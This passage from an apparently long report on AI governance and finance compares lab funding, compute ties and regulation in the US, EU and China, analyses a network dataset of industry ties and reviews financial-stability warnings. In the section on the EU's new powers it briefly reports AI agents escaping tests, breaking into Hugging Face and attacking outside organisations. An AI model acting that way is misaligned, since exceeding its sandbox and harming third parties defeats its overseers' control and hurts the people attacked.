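| Who supplies compute | Large US clouds and specialists such as CoreWeave | US clouds, and Mistral's own data centres | Chinese clouds such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei |
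| Who supplies capital | Cloud companies, Nvidia, other investors | ASML, Nvidia, banks, other investors | Alibaba, Tencent, other investors |
| What labs must show the state | Safety plans and incident reports, under state laws | Technical documents, risk assessments, incident reports, and the model itself on request | A safety assessment before a public launch |
| What the state can end | Public contracts, contractors' use of a model for military work, chip exports | A model's availability in the EU | A service's availability to the public, purchases of foreign chips |

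### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Providers must document how the model works and give other companies the information they need to build on it. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

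Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. (The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times that amount.) The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control among these risks. The Act does not require a lab to get approval before releasing a model.

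Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. Under that chapter, a lab has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

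By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), and the list includes no Chinese lab. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories when the code opened, but the Commission warns that its list may be incomplete, so the lower number does not prove that anyone withdrew.

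### New powers and postponed rules

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

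The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. Anthropic could be fined at most about $138 million in 2026, based on its 2025 revenue. A full year of revenue at its October 2026 rate would raise the limit to about $2.4 billion. Both are far above the maximum fines in California and New York.

A 2026 amendment, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed a different part of the Act. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments as reasons for the delay. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member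 states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

The frontier labs gained little from this delay, because the amendment left their duties as model providers in place and gave the AI Office more power over their products. The office alone now oversees most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It can enter the maker's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. A company that obstructs the office may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause.

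### Does a legal right to information help?

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on the labs' goodwill, as CAISI and the UK institute do. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model in May. Anthropic met officials four or five times about its Mythos model without agreeing to let them test it, although the UK institute had already tested it.

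The new powers came days after a serious failure. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

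The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set covered developers' security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Chinese companies also received requests, according to the news site Arab48.

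The companies replied to the safety questions, but the Commission still lacked complete information. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. She said the labs had filed incident reports, but officials had learned of some cases from the press. A legal duty to report can't produce information that the lab doesn't have, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her explanation that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

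Officials therefore need to test models themselves. The Commission is building secure facilities for this and discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at only 36 when enforcement began.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both labs in December or January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information. Any case will be legally difficult because the Act exempts some research and the agents escaped during internal tests. The Commission might argue that the labs had failed to assess the risks of that research.

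The Commission's power also depends on how much labs want to sell in Europe. A lab can keep a model out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that could process images. Political pressure may also restrain the Commission. When it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

### Mistral's attempt at independence

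The French company Mistral AI is the EU's best-known lab, though it is far smaller than its American competitors. In February 2024 it accepted a small investment from Microsoft and agreed to sell its models through Azure. The deal resembled Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI but was much smaller. Mistral has since looked for other sources of money and compute.

Mistral's most important new tie is to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion. That bought about 11% of the lab, so Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* is wrong to call ASML the majority shareholder. ASML doesn't rent out computing, so Mistral does not have to spend the investment on ASML's services.

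Mistral then borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. ChannelNews' *Mistral AI finance son futur datacenter français par un emprunt* names the seven lenders, including BNP Paribas, HSBC and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. Unlike Amazon or Google, these banks do not sell rival models and have no reason to care which cloud Mistral uses. But Mistral must repay the loan even if demand for its models is poor, much as it would have to meet a minimum commitment to a cloud provider.

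Mistral is also becoming a cloud provider. It bought Koyeb, a French cloud company, and is building a $1.2 billion campus in Sweden. In August 2026 it sold several years' use of data centres it had not yet built. The buyers were ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. ASML is therefore both an investor and a customer. It pays Mistral in both roles, so this financing is not circular.

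Mistral plans to build one gigawatt of capacity (Stanciuc, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, 2026). The site near Paris will have 44 megawatts, and Mistral had aimed for 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. The Paris loan comes to about $19 million per megawatt. At that price, a gigawatt would cost about $19 billion, several times the €3 billion in equity that Mistral announced in September 2026. Mistral says this was the largest equity round ever for a European technology company (LeMagIT, *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »*, 2026). Anthropic raised more than 20 times as much in its November share sale.

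Nvidia invested in that round alongside ASML, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA and ASML Back Mistral’s €3 Billion Round*. Mistral can spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips, so this part of its funding is circular, as in the American deals. Owning data centres makes Mistral less dependent on US clouds, but it still needs a US company's chips, which are subject to US export law. Mistral does not have to publish its contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing it still rents from American companies.

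The French state is tied to Mistral through Bpifrance's loan and Caisse des Dépôts' purchase. In 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. But the Commission's AI Office supervises Mistral's models, rather than the French government, which has the largest interest in the company's success. The separation is imperfect because member states vote on changes to the Act.

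### Registration in China

A Chinese lab must pass an official review before offering a chatbot to the public. The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. They do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

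The lab first assesses its own service against a detailed standard. Among other checks, it compiles at least 2,000 test questions and must show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. It then applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. Apps that use a registered model through an API go through a simpler procedure. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

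Officials can also inspect a service later, and the provider must then explain its training data and algorithms. They can order a provider to correct problems or suspend the service. On paper, the CAC can therefore hold up a release, which CAISI, the UK institute and the AI Office cannot do. But its review focuses on political and other forbidden content. China's guidance on dangers such as loss of control is mostly not binding, so passing the review does not show that a model is safe in the sense Western testing centres mean.

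How officials apply the rules is largely secret. The CAC publishes lists of registered services but not their test results or its reasons for rejecting applicants. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were questioning models directly, and quoted an employee whose lab failed the first time without a clear explanation and took months to pass. A lab in that position has to guess what the regulator wants, so officials have more influence than the written rules give them.

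### Alibaba, Tencent and the labs they fund

Alibaba and Tencent are the Chinese companies most like Amazon and Google in that each runs a large cloud business, trains its own models and invests in independent labs. Both have backed Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. Chen (2026), in *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba’s strategic investments are paying off*, describes Alibaba's AI and chip holdings. Deng (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips*, surveys Tencent's.

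The largest known stake is Alibaba's in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Alibaba's annual report put the stake at about 36% in March 2024, after an investment of roughly $800 million. Moonshot has raised money several times since then, so Alibaba's share has probably fallen. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba provided part of the investment as credit for its cloud, as Microsoft did for OpenAI. Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon and Google to stakes far below 36%.

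DeepSeek was long the exception because it grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the US restricted them. Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that by October 2026 DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan (about $12 billion), with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the main investors. It also says that investors had valued Moonshot at about $50 billion. If the DeepSeek deal closes as reported, Tencent, a cloud provider, will be a major shareholder in even the most self-sufficient Chinese lab.

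Outsiders know much less about what these labs pay for compute, whether they have minimum commitments, or whether an investor can restrict their use of other clouds. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, and its prospectus may reveal some of this, as Anthropic's did.

Chinese labs depend less on clouds to reach customers, because many release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download such a model and run it, so no cloud can be its only seller. Amazon has to pay Anthropic most of what its customers spend on Claude, but it may be able to host an open-weight model without paying the lab, depending on the licence. The lab gives up sales by releasing the weights, which may make it more dependent on investors.

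Open weights also limit what a state can shut down. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. People could still download the model and run it themselves.

### Chips and two governments

Since October 2022, US export controls have limited the chips available to Chinese labs and cloud providers. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions for China that met the limits, but the US later restricted some of those too. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, one of these slower chips, which the US banned from sale to China in 2023. Some Chinese companies have turned to renting chips in foreign data centres.

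The chip shortage probably strengthened the Chinese clouds' position. Tencent told investors in 2025 that it gave its own products priority for scarce chips, which held back its cloud sales. Foreign cloud companies can operate in mainland China only through local partners, so a lab that loses capacity at home has few alternatives. Several Chinese clouds still compete for its business, and Huawei offers both a cloud and its own Ascend chips. Zhipu, which the US government put on a trade blacklist in January 2025, announced a year later that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips. This shows that training without Nvidia is possible, but a single image model is little evidence of what it would cost to move a lab's largest training runs.

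A Chinese lab can lose a supplier because of a decision in Beijing as well as in Washington. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for China. The CAC published no such order, so it is hard to know how strictly companies had to follow it.

### What recurs and what is American

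In the US, Europe and China, labs take money from companies that also do business with them. This is probably because young labs need outside money to cover the cost of compute. US law is unlikely to be the cause, since the three legal systems are very different. Europe differs mainly because it has no cloud company of its own on the scale of Amazon or Alibaba, so Mistral's partners are a machine maker, banks and a chip company.

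The US and China also both have cloud companies that supply a lab and compete with it. Regulators in both countries need information from the labs, but the CAC can refuse to let a chatbot launch until it gets the information it wants. The EU's AI Office has to find out about problems once a model is already on sale.

Very large minimum commitments may be more common in the US than in Europe or China. They require investors and lenders willing to fund hundreds of billions of dollars of construction, and no European or Chinese lab is known to have promised anything close to Anthropic's $895 billion. But outsiders know Anthropic's figure only because of US securities law, and private Chinese contracts might contain similar terms on a smaller scale. Cen and colleagues began their search with 36 model providers, including Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei. As they acknowledge, public documents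 omit private deals, so the absence of a clause from the public record is weak evidence that the contracts lack it.

The US and Britain rely on voluntary testing before release, while the EU and China have each given a regulator legal powers over labs. Public legal battles like Anthropic's with the Pentagon depend on courts that can overrule the executive. A company could bring such a case in the EU, where the Court of Justice can cancel the AI Office's fines, but a Chinese lab would be much less likely to defeat the state in court.

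US law also affects labs that Washington does not regulate. Mistral and the Chinese labs have built their plans around chips designed by an American company, and the US government can decide who may buy those chips. The EU can remove a model from its market and the CAC can close a chatbot in China, but neither has comparable control over the compute of American labs.

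## Is the network of ties becoming more concentrated?

Most deals between labs and their suppliers involve Nvidia's chips and a few large clouds, in Europe and China as well as the United States. But a few well-known contracts are not enough to tell whether ties in general are becoming concentrated among fewer companies. That requires mapping ties across the whole industry, using the same method at several dates.

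### Two maps of the industry

Aguirre drew an early map by hand in 2024. It covers 25 companies, from makers of chip-printing machines to AI labs, and 300 relationships. Twenty-five companies form 300 pairs, so this is the number of pairs Aguirre examined, and some may have had no deal. The map also lists about 80 mergers and acquisitions worth more than $100 million each.

Aguirre found that the leading companies at each stage of production had become large mostly by expanding and rarely by buying rivals. Labs and cloud providers usually worked together through partnerships. Aguirre tentatively attributes this partly to the labs' need to secure compute, and partly to the market being too young to have standard contracts for companies that don't know each other. The map shows the industry at one date, so it cannot show a trend.

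The map by Cen and colleagues is much larger, and its ties have dates. They started with 36 model providers and ran eight Google searches per provider for each month from November 2022 to October 2026. The searches combined the provider's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "merger". Some covered the whole web, and others only TechCrunch, VentureBeat or Yahoo Finance. A language model then read each page twice and recorded every relationship it found, along with who supplied whom, the kind of tie, and whether it was planned, established or over.

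After removing unclear and irrelevant entries, Cen and colleagues had about 100,000 records. They merged different names for the same organisation and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times. They counted repeated reports of the same kind of tie between two organisations at most once a month. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, or edges.

In a check of the language model's accuracy, 45 of 50 randomly chosen records matched the original pages on the article's title, both names, the type of tie and its status. One had the wrong status, and the other four could not be checked. One error in 46 is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. The check covered only recorded ties, so it cannot measure how many real ties the searches missed.

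### Who is at the centre?

The table shows three of Cen and colleagues' measures of importance for the six organisations with the most links. It counts only established business ties, such as supply, investment and partnership. "Betweenness" is high for an organisation that often lies on the shortest path between two others. The last column counts the organisations that each one supplies or funds, either directly or through one intermediary.

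| Organisation | Links | Betweenness | Organisations within two steps downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 1,773 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.120 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 1,598 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 | 1,660 |

The ranking partly reflects where the search began. All 15 of the best-connected organisations were among the 36 starting names. Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent large amounts of compute to labs, were not among the starting names and did not make the top 15. Google had an extra advantage because the searches covered "DeepMind" and "Google AI" separately, and Cen and colleagues later merged the two.

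A different method, SpringRank, places suppliers above the organisations they supply. The chip manufacturer TSMC ranks first, followed by other chip and data-centre companies, while the US military and federal agencies are near the bottom. This ranking makes sense as a description of the flow of goods, but it is a poor guide to power. The Pentagon buys AI and supplies hardly any, yet it was able to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

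The map also contains clusters of organisations with many ties to one another. One includes OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and another includes Anthropic, Amazon, Salesforce, Palantir and US federal agencies. The clusters are also closely connected to each other, with 55% of links running between them.

Nvidia is the main bridge between clusters on the part of the map that covers compute and hardware. It has 165 neighbours outside its own cluster, more than three times as many as AMD, in second place. Among ties that involve models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have similar numbers of outside neighbours. Cen and colleagues treat such bridges as possible chokepoints, whose failure would disrupt many others. But for Emerson, dependence also rests on the available alternatives, and a count of neighbours does not show whether those neighbours could buy their chips elsewhere.

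Organisations in the same cluster can be in conflict. Cen and colleagues group many US agencies as "U.S. federal agencies", so a nuclear safety test of Claude and the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic both count as links between Anthropic and that group. The United States as a country is in a cluster with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, probably because of its trade restrictions on Chinese companies.

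### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures how unevenly companies divide a total. To calculate it, one squares each company's share and adds the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four companies have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the HHI is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Four equal-sized companies would score 0.25. The reciprocal, 1/HHI, gives the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, here about 3.3.

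Cen and colleagues define a company's share as its portion of all reported links between companies. Their network of 3,677 companies has an HHI of 0.020, which makes it as concentrated as a network of 51 companies with equal shares. If all 3,677 had equal shares, the HHI would be 1/3,677, or about 0.00027. The actual figure is about 72 times as high (3,677 ÷ 51).

The table gives the same figures for parts of the network. The last column is calculated from the others.

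| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies | Multiple of the equal-share HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51 | 72 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.012 | 83 | 24 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 0.025 | 40 | 43 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 | 44 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18 | 40 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 | 15 |

Compute and hardware have the highest HHI, which fits Nvidia's position. But their multiple is lower than the whole network's, because the multiple depends heavily on how many small companies the searches happened to find. Adding a thousand startups with one or two links each would raise the multiple a lot but hardly change the HHI. The HHI is therefore the better guide to concentration, and the figure of 72 exaggerates it.

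These scores are also hard to compare with those of ordinary markets. US competition authorities multiply the HHI by 10,000 and, under their 2023 guidelines, consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The whole network scores about 200 on that scale, but it mixes chips, money, data and software, so it is not a single market. And because every link has two ends, no company can have a share above one half. Even if one company took part in every link, the HHI would be barely above 0.25, or 2,500 points.

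### Is concentration rising?

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as more organisations join the network. They calculate three measures for each three-month period from December 2022 to June 2026. The first is the share of links held by the best-connected 10% of companies. The second is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all companies have the same number of links, to 1, when one company has them all. The third, 1/HHI, is the inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and falls as concentration rises.

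The first two measures fell during 2023, but all three trended roughly upward over the whole period, according to the paper. However, a rising 1/HHI indicates falling concentration, because it means the network resembles a larger number of equal companies. Either the paper's statement is wrong and the HHI itself was rising, or the measures disagree.

They can disagree without any mistake in the arithmetic, as an invented example shows:

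| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 20 | 100 |
| Leading 10% | 2 companies with 25% of links each | 10 companies with 8% each |
| Combined share of the leading 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| HHI | 0.139 | 0.064 |
| 1/HHI | 7.2 | 15.5 |

In this example, the gap between the leaders and everyone else has widened, but there are now ten leaders instead of two, and each has a much smaller share. If the sentence is correct as written, something similar has happened in AI. That would fit the contracts, which show labs adding suppliers without dropping their old ones. The published results therefore support the claim that links have become more unequal, but they do not establish that a few companies have gained more control. Other researchers can settle the question by recalculating the trend from the public dataset.

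Even a correct calculation would describe only links between companies, because Cen and colleagues left regulators out of their concentration figures. The wider dataset includes public bodies, but its search terms covered business deals, not testing, lawsuits or rules, so it probably misses many more ties with governments than ties between companies.

### What the links count

Each link in this network represents a reported relationship, regardless of its monetary value. A small software partnership and Anthropic's promise to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon can each add one link in a given month. Cen and colleagues expect that measuring shares by revenue would show higher concentration.

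The seven largest compute deals in Anthropic's October prospectus total about $637 billion. Weighted by dollar value, they give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 0.18, equivalent to between five and six equal suppliers. But Broadcom's share consists of chips it developed with Google, and counting the two companies as one supplier raises the HHI to 0.27, equivalent to fewer than four. These figures are approximate because the deal values mix minimum and maximum payments. They still measure one lab's dependence better than a count of its links does, though the result depends heavily on which companies are treated as separate.

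The links are also weak evidence of how long ties last. Cen and colleagues call a relationship persistent if it appears in the data in many different months. By that measure, Microsoft and OpenAI have the most persistent tie, with journalists reporting investment in all 48 months, partnership in 47 and supply in 39. Together these make up at least 134 of the 37,472 links. The 48 months of investment links reflect repeated coverage, not 48 separate investments.

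A count of months can also hide a change in the relationship. In April 2026, when Microsoft lost its remaining exclusive rights, 35 documents reported the partnership, tied for the most of any link in the data. The month in which the contract loosened most therefore looks like one of the strongest. A ten-year contract that gets little coverage may appear only once, when the companies announce it. About 80% of links rest on a single document.

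Cen and colleagues also removed ties that their sources described as over. The label "established" covers anything that existed or had happened when the article appeared, whether or not the tie continued. A company that loses a partner therefore keeps its old links in the network, with no record of the loss. The public dataset retains the ended ties, so researchers could add them back, but companies announce new deals far more often than the end of old ones.

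### A model of how ties form

Labs might choose cloud providers because many other labs already use them, which would make the network more concentrated over time. Or they might choose each provider for its own merits. Counting links cannot show why the network changes, but statisticians can test such explanations with a stochastic actor-oriented model, an approach developed by Tom Snijders.

The model treats the change between two snapshots of a network as a long series of small decisions. At random moments, one organisation gets a chance to add a tie, drop a tie or do nothing. It gives each option a score, f, and is more likely to choose options with higher scores:

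P(option) = exp(f of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(f) over all options

The score is a weighted sum of features of the network. Suppose that a lab dislikes the cost of extra providers but likes providers that other labs already use:

f = −1 × (number of providers) + 0.5 × (number of other labs those providers serve)

The lab rents from provider A, which serves three other labs. It could add provider B, which serves four, or provider C, which serves none.

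| Option | f | exp(f) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 1.65 | 21% |
| Add B | −2 + 3.5 = 1.5 | 4.48 | 58% |
| Add C | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.61 | 8% |
| Drop A | 0 | 1.00 | 13% |

With these weights, the lab is about seven times as likely to add B as C, so the popular provider tends to become even more popular. If the weight on popularity were zero, B and C would be equally likely. Researchers estimate the weights by simulating the network many times and adjusting the weights until the simulated changes resemble the real ones. A clearly positive weight on popularity would be evidence that concentration reinforces itself.

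The model could also include regulators by letting the strictness of each regulator's rules change along with the ties. One weight would measure whether stricter rules lead labs to change their contracts, and another whether changes in contracts lead regulators to alter their rules. If both influences are real, the groups co-evolve. If both weights fall to about zero once the model includes outside events, such as a new generation of chips, the groups were probably changing in parallel.

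To tell these apart, researchers would need the following:

- the same labs, clouds and regulators at several dates, with the real start and end of each tie
- a dated record of each regulator's rules and enforcement
- the dates of outside events that could have affected everyone
- cases in which a change affected some organisations but not others

The last item is the hardest to replace. If a new rule and a new chip reach every lab in the same month, no statistical model can separate their effects. California's SB 53 has a revenue threshold, so researchers could compare labs just above it with labs just below it, if there were enough of them.

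Cen and colleagues' data do not yet meet these needs. Their links appear and disappear with news coverage, so a month without coverage would look the same in the model as a broken contract. The model also works best when many organisations make many separate choices, whereas in frontier AI a few labs sign a few enormous deals, often combining an investment, a compute contract and a sales agreement on the same day. The estimates would therefore be uncertain even with perfect data.

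### If a lab could not pay

Concentration also matters because trouble at one company can spread to others. Neither of the largest labs seems close to being unable to pay its bills. Even before its November share sale, Anthropic had more than enough cash and short-term investments to cover its obligations for the next year. The danger is greater later in the decade, when its obligations rise.

If a lab did stop paying, its cloud provider would try to rent the machines to someone else. Its loss would then be:

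loss = rent owed × (1 − share of capacity re-let × new rent ÷ old rent)

Suppose the lab owed the provider $10 billion a year. If the lab failed and the provider could rent out 90% of the capacity at the old price, the provider would lose $1 billion a year. If it could rent out only half, at half the price, it would lose $7.5 billion. The provider would therefore lose much less if the lab failed because customers preferred its rivals, since those rivals would want the capacity, than if the lab failed because demand for AI collapsed.

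If demand collapsed, losses could spread in several ways. The cloud provider would earn less, and any shares it held in the lab would fall in value. It would probably order fewer chips and build fewer data centres, which would hurt chipmakers and builders. Companies that had guaranteed data-centre debts, as Google has, might have to pay. Nvidia has also backed the debts of other companies in the industry, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

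Loops in the network mean that one failure can hurt the same company in several ways. Cen and colleagues trace a loop that begins with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped to found the investment firm MGX, which bought shares in OpenAI, which buys computing from Microsoft. This doesn't show that the same dollars passed from one company to the next. But if OpenAI failed, Microsoft could lose money as its supplier, as its shareholder and, less directly, through the stake in G42.

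A lab's failure could hurt even companies with no tie to it, because lenders might then charge more to finance every similar data centre or refuse to lend at all. Specialist cloud providers that depend on borrowing, such as CoreWeave, would be especially exposed. Other labs might then lose computing capacity they had been counting on, though they could also take over the failed lab's customers and machines.

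### The Bank of England's warning

In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank said this was linking parts of the global financial system more closely and making stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

The Bank of England estimated the exposure of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre networks, at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans. The figure is the total the companies might have to pay, not a forecast of losses. Outsiders struggle to tell who would bear a loss because much of the exposure does not appear as debt in the companies' accounts, and one company can be a project's lender,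 customer and supplier at once.

Hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales were on course to more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England expected outside investors, mostly lenders, to fund about half of AI infrastructure spending over the following five years.

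The Bank also worries about investors who buy with borrowed money. When prices fall, they may have to sell quickly, which pushes prices down further. In July it had warned that many of them held similar positions, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Hedge funds also use borrowed money to hold government bonds, so a fall in AI shares could lead to sales in markets unrelated to AI.

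So far, this has mostly not happened. The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* reports that AI and chip shares fell sharply in July and some investors had to sell, but markets kept working normally. Major share indices also fell by 4–6% in the three months before the November report (The Business Times), again with little effect on other markets. These episodes offer only limited reassurance, because they tested how markets cope with falling share prices, not with a large lab or data-centre company failing to repay its debts. However, Business Standard reports that some private credit funds had become choosier about data-centre deals.

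On the day of its warning, the Bank also set out plans to reduce the capital that some British banks must hold against losses, which suggests that it did not expect an immediate crisis at those banks. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, quote the Bank's deputy governor Katharine Braddick as calling the risk of a turn against AI "a very live part of our supervision". But the Bank supervises lenders, and has no comparable authority over the American labs and cloud companies whose contracts create the exposure.

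The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that circular financing makes it difficult to see how much real demand there is for AI. This makes all these risks harder to judge. If suppliers' money supports part of the labs' spending, investors may not learn how much customers are willing to pay until that support stops.

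## Does secrecy change how ties form and last?

Outsiders cannot tell who would bear a loss on AI debt, partly because many of the contracts are private. Labs, cloud providers and governments also hide research methods, test results and the rules for deciding which models to test.

| Who keeps the secret | From whom | What they hide | What weakens the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Its cloud provider | Models, research methods, plans | The provider runs the machines and often sells the models |
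| Lab or cloud provider | Governments and the public | Test results, pace of research, contract terms | Disclosure laws, outside evaluators, stock-market filings |
| Government | The public, and sometimes the labs | Test thresholds and findings | Questions from Congress, leaks |

Secrecy might make a lab avoid partners that could copy it, make partners attach more conditions to what they share, and make regulators learn more slowly.

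### What a cloud provider can learn about a lab

A cloud provider learns about a lab's plans before training begins. To build capacity in time, it has to know how many chips the lab wants, of which type and by when. This gives the provider a fair idea of the size and timing of the lab's next model. A provider that resells the lab's models also knows who buys them, because it bills the customers. FTC staff found that at least one provider saw its partner's revenue every week, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms.

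Once the lab starts using the machines, the provider can tell from usage data roughly when a large training run begins and whether it ends early. The same data could help a regulator spot the run. A provider learns far more if it has rights to the lab's technology. Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft access to confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest, while Anthropic has granted Amazon no comparable rights.

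A contract can forbid a cloud provider from using a lab's information for anything except running the service, or from sharing it with staff who build competing models. But the lab rarely sees what happens inside the provider, and would find it very hard to prove that a rival used the lab's plans to set a lower price or design a better chip.

Encryption depends less on trust. It protects stored files and data moving between machines, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on them. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside the processor, where the machine's owner should not be able to read them. It does not hide how many chips the lab is using. It also does not help when the lab and the provider design a chip together, because the lab's engineers have to explain what their future models will need.

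### Why young companies accept partners that could copy them

Start-ups faced this problem long before AI labs did. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) calls it the "sharks" dilemma, in which the partner with the most useful resources may also be the most likely to take the start-up's technology. The study followed 701 American technology start-ups through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. For each round, it recorded whether an established company invested or the start-up relied on safer investors, such as venture capital firms, which mainly want the start-up to succeed.

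About one funding round in five included a corporate investor. Start-ups were more likely to accept one when they were raising a lot of money or worked in an industry that needs expensive factories. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount raised increased the probability by 10%, while the same increase in the need for manufacturing increased it by 4%. A need for marketing help had no clear effect, perhaps because start-ups can get it through revenue-sharing deals without selling shares.

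Start-ups also took the risk of accepting corporate money more often in industries where secrecy protects inventions well, and in later funding rounds, when their products were more mature and harder for an investor to redirect. Strong patents had no clear effect, possibly because patents put off corporate investors, many of whom invest to get access to the technology.

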